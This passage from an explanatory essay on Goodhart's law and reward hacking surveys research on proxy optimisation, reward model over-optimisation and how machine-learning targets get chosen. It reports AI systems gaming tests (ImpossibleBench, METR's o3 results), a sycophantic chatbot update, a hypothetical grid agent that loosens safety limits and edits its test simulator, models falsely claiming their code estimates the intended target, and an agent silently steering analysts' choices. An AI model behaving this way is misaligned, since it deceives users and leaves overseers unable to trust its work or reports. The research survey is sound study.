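- *Causal.* The measure and the need go together because something else drives both, so raising the measure does nothing for the need. Informative answers tend to be long, but a chatbot that learns to write longer answers may only add padding.
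- *Adversarial.* Somebody who knows about the measure games it. When search engines ranked web pages by their keywords, site owners stuffed their pages with keywords.

One failure can combine several of these. The hospital's ban on intensive care transfers was far more extreme than anything it had tried before, and the ban cut transfers without making anyone healthier.

### Choosing the best of a thousand options

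Regressional failure is the easiest to calculate. Suppose the hospital uses a simulator to score possible ward routines. Each routine's true benefit V is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The simulator's error is a separate draw from the same distribution, and the score is M = V + error.

If a routine scores m, its expected benefit is m/2. The two parts have the same distribution and the hospital sees only their sum, so it has no reason to expect one part to be larger than the other. More generally, for independent normal terms with mean 0,

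E[V | M = m] = m × var(V) / (var(V) + var(error)).

Suppose the hospital picks the highest score out of 1,000. M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 4.6, and its true benefit is about 2.3. If the hospital could see V directly, it would get 3.2. By using M instead, it loses almost a third of the possible benefit and expects twice what it will get, but it still does much better than by choosing at random.

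More searching keeps helping in this example because very large errors are rare. Suppose instead that a bug affects 1% of the routines, chosen at random, and makes their errors typically 20 times as large. The table shows average results for the routine with the highest score.

| Routines compared | M without the bug | V without the bug | V with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
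| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

With ten routines, the bug usually affects none. With 1,000, it affects about ten, and one of those nearly always gets the top score, around 30, with almost no real benefit. The simulator scores the other 99% as accurately as before, so a test on a few dozen routines could easily miss the problem.

An error has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines the effect of very strong optimisation. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which increasing M further does not improve V, from a strong one, in which it makes V worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to cases where the measure's errors are not independent of V.

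The bug in the table affects routines at random, so the winner is about as good as a randomly chosen routine. The result would be worse if the worst routines had the largest errors. For example, a simulator that counted each death on the ward as an avoided transfer would make its largest errors on the routines with the most deaths.

A hospital that knew which scores the bug had affected could trust them less. By the formula above, it should keep half of an ordinary score and only 1/401 of an affected one. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest variant to beat for this reason. Halving every score would not change which routine ranks first, but it would stop the hospital from expecting too much. The correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and a search is most likely to find errors nobody knew about.

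### Leaving out part of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study an objective that is accurate about some of the things people value and ignores the rest. Their model makes these assumptions:

- The world has L attributes that people value, and overall value U rises with each of them.
- The objective includes only J of these attributes, where J is less than L, and it rises with each one it includes.
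- The attributes share limited resources. A state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C rises with every attribute, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The system keeps changing the world until the objective is as high as it can go.

If such a system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lowest possible value. Suppose the system stopped while some omitted attribute was still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly without reducing the objective's value and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would increase the objective's value, so the state could not have been final.

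Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. People's attention is limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement quality are the easiest to measure, so the designers put only those two in the objective.

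Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with 4 for revenue, 4 for engagement, 5 for diversity and 5 for well-being, a total of 18. It can first use up some spare attention to raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, which brings the total to 20, the highest possible. After that, it can raise revenue and engagement only by taking from diversity and well-being. It ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and 0 for the other two, so the total falls to about 14.1. The objective, which is revenue plus engagement, rises throughout, from 8 to 10 to about 14.1.

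A stronger theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. It requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Optimisation will then eventually push overall value, U, down to any given level, however low, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this proviso matters a great deal. If an omitted attribute can't fall very far, complete optimisation may still leave people better off than they were. If the website had started with 2 of everything, a total of 8, finishing at 14.1 would have been a large improvement. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition excludes any scale of value that has a worst possible score, though optimisation can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

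Neth proposes a simpler condition under which complete optimisation must leave people worse off than when it began. Some omitted attribute must be above its minimum at the start, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum must be worse than the starting state. The website that started at 18 meets this condition, because with no community well-being the other three attributes can total at most 17.3. The condition seems plausible for many institutions that already work fairly well. Like the original theorem, though, it describes only where optimisation ends, not how long the good phase lasts.

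A broader concern, noted in the summary of reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), is how far the results apply to current real-world settings. One reason for doubt is that real systems rarely control everything needed to drive an attribute to its minimum. A recommendation algorithm can remove almost all diversity from a feed, but it has much less power over whether people have friends.

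Putting every attribute in the objective does not solve the problem if the weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant's AI agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With some weightings, its best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction entirely. The website can also do worse with all four attributes in its objective than with two. If revenue has ten times the weight of each of the others, the website ends with about 9.9 for revenue and about 1 for each of the other three, a total of about 12.8.

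### When an objective is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect objective can ever be completely safe to improve. Let π stand for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let M(π) and V(π) be the average scores it earns on the objective and on the thing people want. The pair M and V is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

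M(π′) > M(π) but V(π′) < V(π).

In other words, somebody could switch from π to π′, see the measure improve and be worse off.

Suppose a cleaning robot's owner wants both the kitchen and the bathroom clean, so V is the number of clean rooms, but M counts only the kitchen. If the robot's only options are to clean neither room, one room or both, the pair is unhackable. Any switch that raises M adds a clean kitchen, so V can't fall even if the bathroom is left dirty. If the robot can also clean a room only on some days, the pair becomes hackable. A policy that cleans the kitchen half the time and the bathroom always has M = 0.5 and V = 1.5. Switching to one that cleans the kitchen 60% of the time and never cleans the bathroom raises M to 0.6 but lowers V to 0.6.

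The general result is that, on the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, M and V are unhackable only if they rank the policies in exactly the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same is true of any set that contains a policy and all slight variations of it. This includes the set of policies that come within a small margin of the best, so keeping to nearly ideal behaviour doesn't avoid the problem.

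This happens because a policy's score depends on how often it leads to each situation, weighted by that situation's reward. If M and V use genuinely different weights, some small change in those frequencies raises M and lowers V. A set of policies that allows small changes in every direction includes that change, but a finite list may not. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, provided they don't all lead to the same situations equally often, there are imperfect objectives that are useful and unhackable.

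Being unhackable is a demanding standard, because a single bad switch makes a measure hackable. Hackability does not mean that training will make that switch, or that the harm will be large. The robot that maximises M always cleans the kitchen, and its owner is better off than with no robot.

### Bad search results, angry feeds and a flattering chatbot

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi et al., 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%. People had to search again when their first search failed, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were so bad.

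Nobody was looking for this bug, but anyone who chose between versions of Bing by short-term searches and revenue would have kept it. A program that tried thousands of changes and kept whatever raised revenue would probably find similar bugs.

Kohavi and colleagues suggested a better measure by splitting up the number of searches:

searches per month = users × visits per user × searches per visit.

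Good results should mean that people need fewer searches on each visit and come back more often. Bing therefore had reason to aim for more visits per user. Total searches per user had hidden the fault because it combined the number of visits, which should go up, with the number of searches per visit, which should usually go down.

Social media feeds raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Twitter's algorithm chose posts largely by predicting clicks, replies and likes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the algorithm's choices for about 800 users in early 2023 with a chronological feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Among political posts, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. The algorithm's political posts also made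 users feel worse about the other side, and users did not prefer them to the political posts in the chronological feed.

Across all posts, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement had some value as a measure. The failure was concentrated in politics, where an infuriating post can attract many replies from people who would rather not have seen it. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer posts from the other political side, so what people say they want is an imperfect measure too.

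In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them on when they were being impulsive. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

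The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and trusted the positive numbers. This account of the cause is OpenAI's own, and the company had made several changes at once, so the ratings may not be the only cause. They could still mislead, because people may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with them, and a rating given seconds later can't reflect how the advice turned out.

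### Over-optimising a reward model

Chatbot developers often can't ask a person to judge every answer during training. Instead, they collect people's choices of the better answer from pairs, and train a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices. This is one way to infer an objective instead of writing it down. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

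At first, higher scores usually go with better answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation then pushes the chatbot towards kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's own training data. Superficial features such as length, confidence and neat formatting can start to dominate the score. To limit this, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and maximise

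E[reward] − β × KL(new chatbot ‖ original chatbot).

KL divergence measures how different the new chatbot's answers are from the original's, and β sets how strongly training penalises that difference. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that this kind of training improves quality when the objective is stable and accurate, but can amplify the reward model's faults when it is not.

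The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge huge numbers of answers would have been too expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the true judge. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised chatbots against those. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed two simple curves:

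- picking the best of n answers: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning, which trains the chatbot itself: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the faults offset them. This β is different from the one in the penalty. On the best-of-n curve, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Larger reward models and more comparison data allowed more optimisation before the true score declined.

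These curves are now mostly of historical interest. The models were small by current standards, and the "true" judge was itself an imperfect model. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to game the reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold once models could do so.

Later experiments showed that developers can reduce the decline. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously, for example by using the lowest. This practically eliminated over-optimisation when picking the best of n answers, and also worked with reinforcement learning when they added a small KL penalty. The method helps when the reward models make different mistakes, but much less when they all give high scores to flattery.

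Heavy tails also matter for the KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues (2024) prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a chatbot can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. They tested reward models that seemed to have light tails, but warn that future sources of reward may be different.

Gao and colleagues' models could not game their tests, but later models sometimes do. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2026) gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version. METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see exactly how the scoring worked, and in under 1% on another. Both results are from models that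 are now older, and the rates vary greatly with the task.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Optimising an imperfect objective nearly always gives less than the best possible result, but that is no reason to avoid it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing a system with what would happen if nobody deployed it. The hospital that got 2.3 units of benefit when 3.2 were possible did well by this standard. A robot that knocks over a vase does some harm, but "catastrophic" should describe only a system that undoes much of what people have already achieved.

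Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic objectives can pass very strict tests. A developer might check that an AI system's values differ from people's by more than some tolerance in only a tiny share of situations. However small the tolerance and the share, some objective passes this check and still leads to the worst possible outcome when the system optimises it strongly enough. One such objective matches people's true values except for a very narrow spike at the worst state. The spike is too thin for random tests to find reliably, but it is the highest point, so a perfect optimiser chooses it. The guarantee that choosing by M loses at most 2ε does not apply, because the error at the spike is larger than ε.

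Cross and colleagues illustrate the danger with two trains approaching a junction. People value the four settings of the switches at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last setting causes a crash. The AI system assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the crash. Suppose that without optimisation a crash has a 1% chance and the other settings 33% each. One kind of optimiser in the paper multiplies each chance by e^(k × the system's value), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A larger k means stronger optimisation.

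| Strength k | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 38% | 0.56 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.16 |

Maximising reward minus a KL penalty produces the same formula, with k equal to 1/β. Moderate optimisation raises the average value, as developers hope, but it also makes a crash seven times as likely, which is a reason to track the worst outcomes separately from the average. A railway would rightly refuse the setting with k = 10, and would also say that 0 is far too high a value for a crash.

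*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, makes a more general argument about objectives that reward outcomes, however the system brings them about. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and disaster requires great competence. They imagine a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. An incompetent agent could not get these changes accepted.

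Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's values a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D.

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Suppose an acceptable average score is 0.5, the term describing an unrelated objective is 0.01, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the objective must contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes.

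That is a manageable amount of data. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure because they think that describing one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They also assume that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, whereas in practice someone who learns that people dislike blackouts in Paris can guess that people also dislike them in Lyon. They prove another version in which outcomes within a group share the same value, and argue that the data requirement would still be enormous, but they leave most kinds of generalisation to future work. How well AI systems generalise people's values probably matters most here, and the theorem mostly settles that by assumption.

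Both papers give reasons for optimism. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked objective is not particularly natural, that the most natural objectives to pass a strict test would probably be well aligned, and that they have shown only that dangerous ones exist. Marklund and colleagues note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured how often optimising an imperfect objective eventually lowered the true score in small simulated worlds. This happened in about a fifth of their experiments, which is a minority but too many to ignore.

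These results are reassuring about moderate optimisation with familiar options, which describes most of today's specialised systems. They are weaker evidence about much more capable systems. Developers could fix the benign cases because they noticed them in time, and a stronger search reaches options that the developers did not anticipate and the training data did not cover. But a proof that a catastrophic objective exists is not evidence that training will produce it. Estimating that risk would require knowing which objectives training tends to produce, which Cross and colleagues' model does not include.

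Limiting optimisation is a sensible response to this uncertainty. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information about people's values can be better than having no information, if its designers choose it well and limit optimisation by the right amount. The theorem does not specify that amount. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires people to notice in time and be able to switch the system off.

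A method called quantilisation limits the search in advance by having the system pick at random from, say, the top 1% of options instead of taking the one with the highest score. When the hospital's simulator had its bug, the highest-scoring of 1,000 routines had an average benefit of only 0.1. A random choice from the ten highest would average about 1.2, because more than half of them would be good routines with ordinary errors. Without the bug, choosing this way would reduce the average benefit from 2.3 to about 1.9. That is a fairly small loss in return for protection if the hospital doesn't know whether its simulator has such a bug.

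## How the wrong task gets chosen

Choosing at random from the ten best routines protects the hospital against a bug in its simulator, but not against scoring the wrong thing. The data team chose transfers to intensive care as its measure before it optimised anything. The team was competent, and it preferred that measure for ordinary reasons that most data teams share.

Transfers were already recorded in the database, but the team would have needed an experiment to learn which patients a visit would help. Predicting transfers also gave the team a good score to show the board, partly because doctors order transfers for reasons recorded in the same database. A label like that can be easier to predict than the outcome people care about, so a team that compares labels by accuracy may well pick a worse one. The night nurses could have explained that nobody has time to check on patients at 3 a.m.,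 but they weren't part of the discussion.

### From better leads to a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a company's data science team and follows a project on car loans for people with poor credit. The company wanted to sell car dealers better "leads", meaning people the dealers could lend to. Nothing in the data identified a good lead, so managers and data scientists worked through several versions of the question. They settled, roughly, on whether a person's credit score was above or below a cut-off. A model can be trained to predict that, but whether a lead is good also depends on the dealer.

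Passi and Barocas conclude that the definition of a problem is "always negotiated and elastic", and that the available data and methods shape it as much as the goals do. Guides for practitioners tend to treat defining the problem as a conversation at the start of a project. In the first step of CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted of these guides, the team converts the business's aims into a data-mining problem, but the guide gives very little detail on how. Some negotiation is useful, since managers often find out what they want by seeing what is possible with the data. But each small change can look sensible, and the team may never compare the final problem with the original one.

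The choice of target also affects who loses out. An employer looking for "good" sales staff may choose to predict sales figures when another target would serve the business equally well and exclude fewer people from a particular group.

Sometimes a team formulates a problem skilfully but leaves out an important need because it is working for someone other than the people who have that need. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how much of a discount it would take to attract each applicant. A university with $20,000 a year to spend could pay one poor student's full tuition. If it instead splits the money into four $5,000 discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere, those four still pay $15,000 a year each, or $240,000 in total over four years. The task is technically good because it estimates the effect of an offer on each person, as the phone company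 should have done before calling its customers. But it is designed to raise the university's income, and poorer applicants with the same qualifications lose out.

### What builders say about failed projects

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024), Ryseff, De Bruhl and Newberry of RAND, an American research organisation, asked 65 data scientists and engineers who build AI systems why projects fail. All had at least five years' experience. The leading cause was that the people commissioning a project misunderstood, or failed to communicate, what problem they needed AI to solve. For example, managers may ask for a model that sets a product's price, and get the price that sells the most items when they wanted the one that makes the most profit. Other causes included a lack of suitable data and a greater interest in using the latest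 technology than in solving the users' problem.

Kimball also blamed poor communication for this error in 1957, so the explanation has at least lasted. But RAND's evidence is the opinion of builders, who may see their managers' mistakes more easily than their own. An engineer who never asked how the price would be used could blame the failure on a badly written request. We also can't learn from the interviews what share of failed projects had the wrong task, because nobody sampled projects and examined them.

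### Fifty-five possible targets

Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026) tested one of these pressures directly in an experiment, reported in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. They asked 48 university students to choose what a model should predict. All had completed at least a machine-learning course or tutorial, and 33 had applied machine learning to a real problem.

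The data came from a survey of college students during the COVID-19 pandemic. One task was to find students whose academic performance had suffered, and the other was to find students whose mental health had suffered. The survey had no column for either. Participants could choose from ten yes-or-no answers, such as whether a student felt worried about their mental health. They could use one answer alone or join two with "or", which gives 10 + 45 = 55 possible targets. Each time they tried a target, the software trained a model and showed its sensitivity, the share of students with that label whom the model found.

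There were four versions of the software:

- *Baseline* showed how well each model performed and recommended nothing.
- *Performance First* ranked the 55 targets by performance.
- *Relevance First* ranked them by relevance to the goal, and also showed performance once somebody selected a target.
- *Pareto Front* showed both scores and put first the targets that no other target beat on both.

A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the wording of each target with the wording of the goal. Each participant did both tasks, using a different version for each, so 24 people used each version.

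People chose less relevant targets when the software showed them only performance. The researchers measured the gaps with Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations; 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Baseline users chose targets 1.16 lower in relevance than Pareto Front users, and 1.14 lower than Relevance First users. If the scores were roughly normal, the typical Baseline choice was less relevant than about 88% of the Pareto Front choices. Baseline users' models were more sensitive, by 0.84. Performance First gave similar results to Baseline, with relevance 1.34 lower than under Pareto Front and sensitivity 1.13 higher.

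On average, baseline users first tried highly relevant targets, then drifted towards those that scored better. Afterwards, users of all four versions described their choices as "moderately relevant" and were about equally confident in them.

This resembles the search for the best ward routine, except that people are now searching among tasks. Joining two answers with "or" can also raise the score, because it makes the label more common, and a model trained on a more common label usually flags more people. That can increase its sensitivity even if it is no better at distinguishing people who are struggling from those who aren't.

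Still, choosing a less relevant target isn't always a mistake. Guo and colleagues note that doctors would like 12 hours' warning of sepsis, but a reliable warning three hours ahead may help them more than an unreliable one at 12. The participants were told to weigh both relevance and performance, and there was no correct answer. The experiment shows that the display changed how people made the trade-off, but it is weaker evidence that they chose badly.

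Guo and colleagues think fast feedback encouraged the drift, because people who have to wait for each result will probably stick to a few relevant ideas. That is plausible, but all four versions gave fast feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of showing one number without the other. It is also somewhat circular to judge people's choices by a relevance score that half of the versions displayed, but the pattern was the same when the researchers used a score based on participants' own comparisons of the targets.

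Using students as participants could bias the result in either direction. A school administrator who had worked with struggling students for years might ignore a tempting sensitivity score, but might also ignore a relevance score based on wording. A professional may have a manager who wants a high number quickly, a pressure the participants did not face. Participants also had at most 15 minutes per task and could not ask anyone what the model was for.

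### When a language model chooses the target

Many analysts now ask a language model to write their code. If they only describe the data, the language model chooses what to estimate and which records to learn from. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether language models detect decision dependency, the influence of past decisions on the outcomes in the data.

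The test used three settings. In child welfare, the model should estimate the chance of another report about a child if the agency does not investigate. In healthcare, it should estimate a patient's costs without a care programme, and in employment, a person's earnings without job training. Each request included a description of the problem, a list of the columns and ten example rows. The code passed if it used a recognised way to estimate the outcome without the intervention. Accepted methods were to train only on people who got no help, to include the past decision as an input and set it to "no help" when predicting, or to weight the untreated cases to represent everyone.

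Eleven models from OpenAI and Anthropic each answered 30 times for every combination of prompt and dataset. Six were older, and five, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were new in September 2026. The most basic of the seven prompts gave no hint about past decisions. Three others described in plain language how help changes outcomes and when people would use the predictions. The remaining three gave technical instructions, and the most detailed specified the target, the assumption needed to estimate it and the procedure. The table shows how often the code passed under three of the seven prompts.

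| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No hint | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Simplest plain description | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Simplest plain description | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Full specification | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Full specification | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models can do this. Nearly all of them did so when given a plain account of how help affects outcomes, even when the account left the target implicit. Without that account, they usually answered the question as written, much as Kimball's busy statistician did with the particle sizes.

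The 23% for child welfare is an average across models that performed very differently. Opus 5.5 got 24 of its 30 answers right, Claude Fable 5.1 got 7, and the other three models got three right between them. The 78% for employment may be partly due to memory. The data come from a job-training study that causal inference researchers have analysed for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from that literature.

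The mistake probably matters least in healthcare, even though the 2% there looks worst. Only about 0.9% of the patients in those data were in the care programme. If the programme changed each enrolled patient's costs by a hypothetical $5,000, including them would shift the average by only $45. The error would be larger for the kinds of patient who often enrol. A bigger problem in healthcare is using cost to stand for health need, which the researchers acknowledge and deliberately left out of the test.

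The newer models often described the problem in words but did not fix it in the code. Without a hint, this happened in 57% of child-welfare answers, 40% of healthcare answers and 14% of employment answers. The explanation included a warning that the code did not estimate what would happen without help in 63 of the 86 child-welfare cases and all 21 employment cases, but in only 25 of the 60 healthcare cases. A reader could act on such a warning, but someone who ran the code without reading the explanation would get the wrong estimate.

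Outright false assurances were rarer. With no hint, about 1% of the newer models' answers claimed to estimate the intended target when the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it. Among older models, the rate was 4% with no hint and 8% under the three plain-language prompts. Mentioning the target seems to have led some older models to claim they were estimating it when they weren't.

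Correct code can also rest on unexamined assumptions. When simply told to learn from untreated cases, the models almost always did. But the newer models stated at least one of the assumptions that make this valid in only 21% of their correct answers, and the older models in 2%. One such assumption is that the screener's decision was unrelated to any danger the records don't show.

The study used synthetic records for child welfare and healthcare, and nobody ran the code. Another language model scored most of the answers, although in a check on the newer models, it and a researcher agreed in 104 of 105 cases on whether the code passed. The models had one attempt and could not ask questions, and there was no human comparison group. Human data scientists commonly pool all past records, so a language model that gets child welfare right 23% of the time could be better or worse than the person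 it is helping.

### Analysts who followed their agents

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often experts overrule an AI agent when the question has more than one reasonable answer. They gave 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, data from a fictional farming cooperative that pays for an advisory service. The analysts had to estimate what the service achieved and recommend whether to expand or end it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs the code itself.

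*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analysts made and the options for each. They could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. The first measure may suit a farm short of land, and the second a farm short of money. The analysts also had to choose a method of comparison, decide whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled, and decide whether big farms should count for more.

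For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about decided which option the agent would favour. The agent's hidden instructions were to argue honestly for that option, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data were clearly against it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Zhang and Coston report that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For the measure of productivity, they chose it 92% of the time. Some probably had no view until the agent offered one. But among those who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed.

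The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The four earlier flips mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, they alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An agent that influences what people measure can therefore influence their conclusion without arguing for it.

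When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. A manager who reads such a report would have little reason to suspect that the agent had influenced the analyst's choice of measure.

Because both options were always defensible, following the agent was never an error in itself. The study gives good evidence about who decides between such options, but little about whether experts would accept a plainly wrong target. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and experts who knew the subject might have argued back more. KIberblick adds that nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis, and that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started.

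The agent was also instructed to take sides, which ordinary agents are not. But ordinary agents may still have consistent preferences. In a separate check, an agent without that instruction chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many teams using the same agent could all measure the same thing, and their agreement would look like independent support for it.

### Better, or only faster?

AI help does seem to improve the work that comes after the choice of task. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the farming study, reports serious flaws in method or code in about 55% of analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with it. The typical time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Some of the gap could reflect differences between the two groups if people were not randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Fewer coding errors would benefit any hospital by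 making the answer to the written question more reliable, whether or not it was the right question.

Speed can also hide a loss of understanding. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less of the test. The study can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions, because it had only 20 participants and they chose how much to delegate.

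Figures from researchers are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists and found that regular users of coding agents posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same field and at the same career stage, but did not submit more papers to journals. The early adopters may already have been more productive, and the survey didn't measure the quality of the work.

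AI could plausibly improve formulation itself. When training a model takes weeks, a team may test one label and keep it. With an agent, the same team could train models on five labels in an afternoon and compare which patients each one selects. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the fault in the cost label through this kind of comparison. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, showing relevance beside performance led to more relevant choices, and the Pareto Front version may also have saved time (about five minutes a task, compared with nearly seven for Baseline). Language models can also provide information that an analyst may not have. The newer ones mentioned decision dependency in 80% of child-welfare answers without any hint.

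So far, though, these improvements depend on favourable conditions. Either the software has to show what is relevant, or the person writing the prompt has to explain how past decisions changed the outcomes. Call screeners and nurses are the people most likely to know how those decisions mattered, so builders who use an agent still need to talk to them.

None of these experiments measured whether the chosen task served the need once a system for it was in use. A more direct test would randomly give some teams an agent and others none, and let all of them interview the staff before choosing a target. Specialists who didn't know which teams had the agent could then judge the targets, and a trial could test the best targets on real decisions.

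Until somebody runs such a test, the hospital can only guess how much an agent would help. If the data team asks for a model that predicts transfers, it will probably get competent code for one. If a nurse adds that the rapid-response team visited ten patients a night and that some recovered because of those visits, a new model will very likely handle those patients correctly, but it may still predict transfers.

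## Systems that infer the objective instead of being given it

The nurse's extra sentence corrects one omission in the data team's request, but nobody can list in advance everything that matters on a ward. Some researchers therefore want machines to treat every instruction as incomplete and work out what the person who gave it was trying to achieve.

### Bottles, war games and King Midas

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener, a mathematician who helped found the study of automatic control, imagined a bottle factory whose program maximises output. The owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsellable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also worried about machines that learn to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, such a machine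 might win by those rules and destroy the country.

Wiener advised people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they want. His advice was for machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people can't step in before the action is complete. A badly stated purpose does less harm when people can catch the mistake early, as when a factory owner counts the bottles every Friday and so loses at most a week's production.

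Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot to exclude his food and his family. The story also appears in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote. While Wiener asked people to state the right purpose, Russell and these colleagues propose building machines that are uncertain about the purpose and use what people say and do as evidence about it.

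### What a contract leaves out

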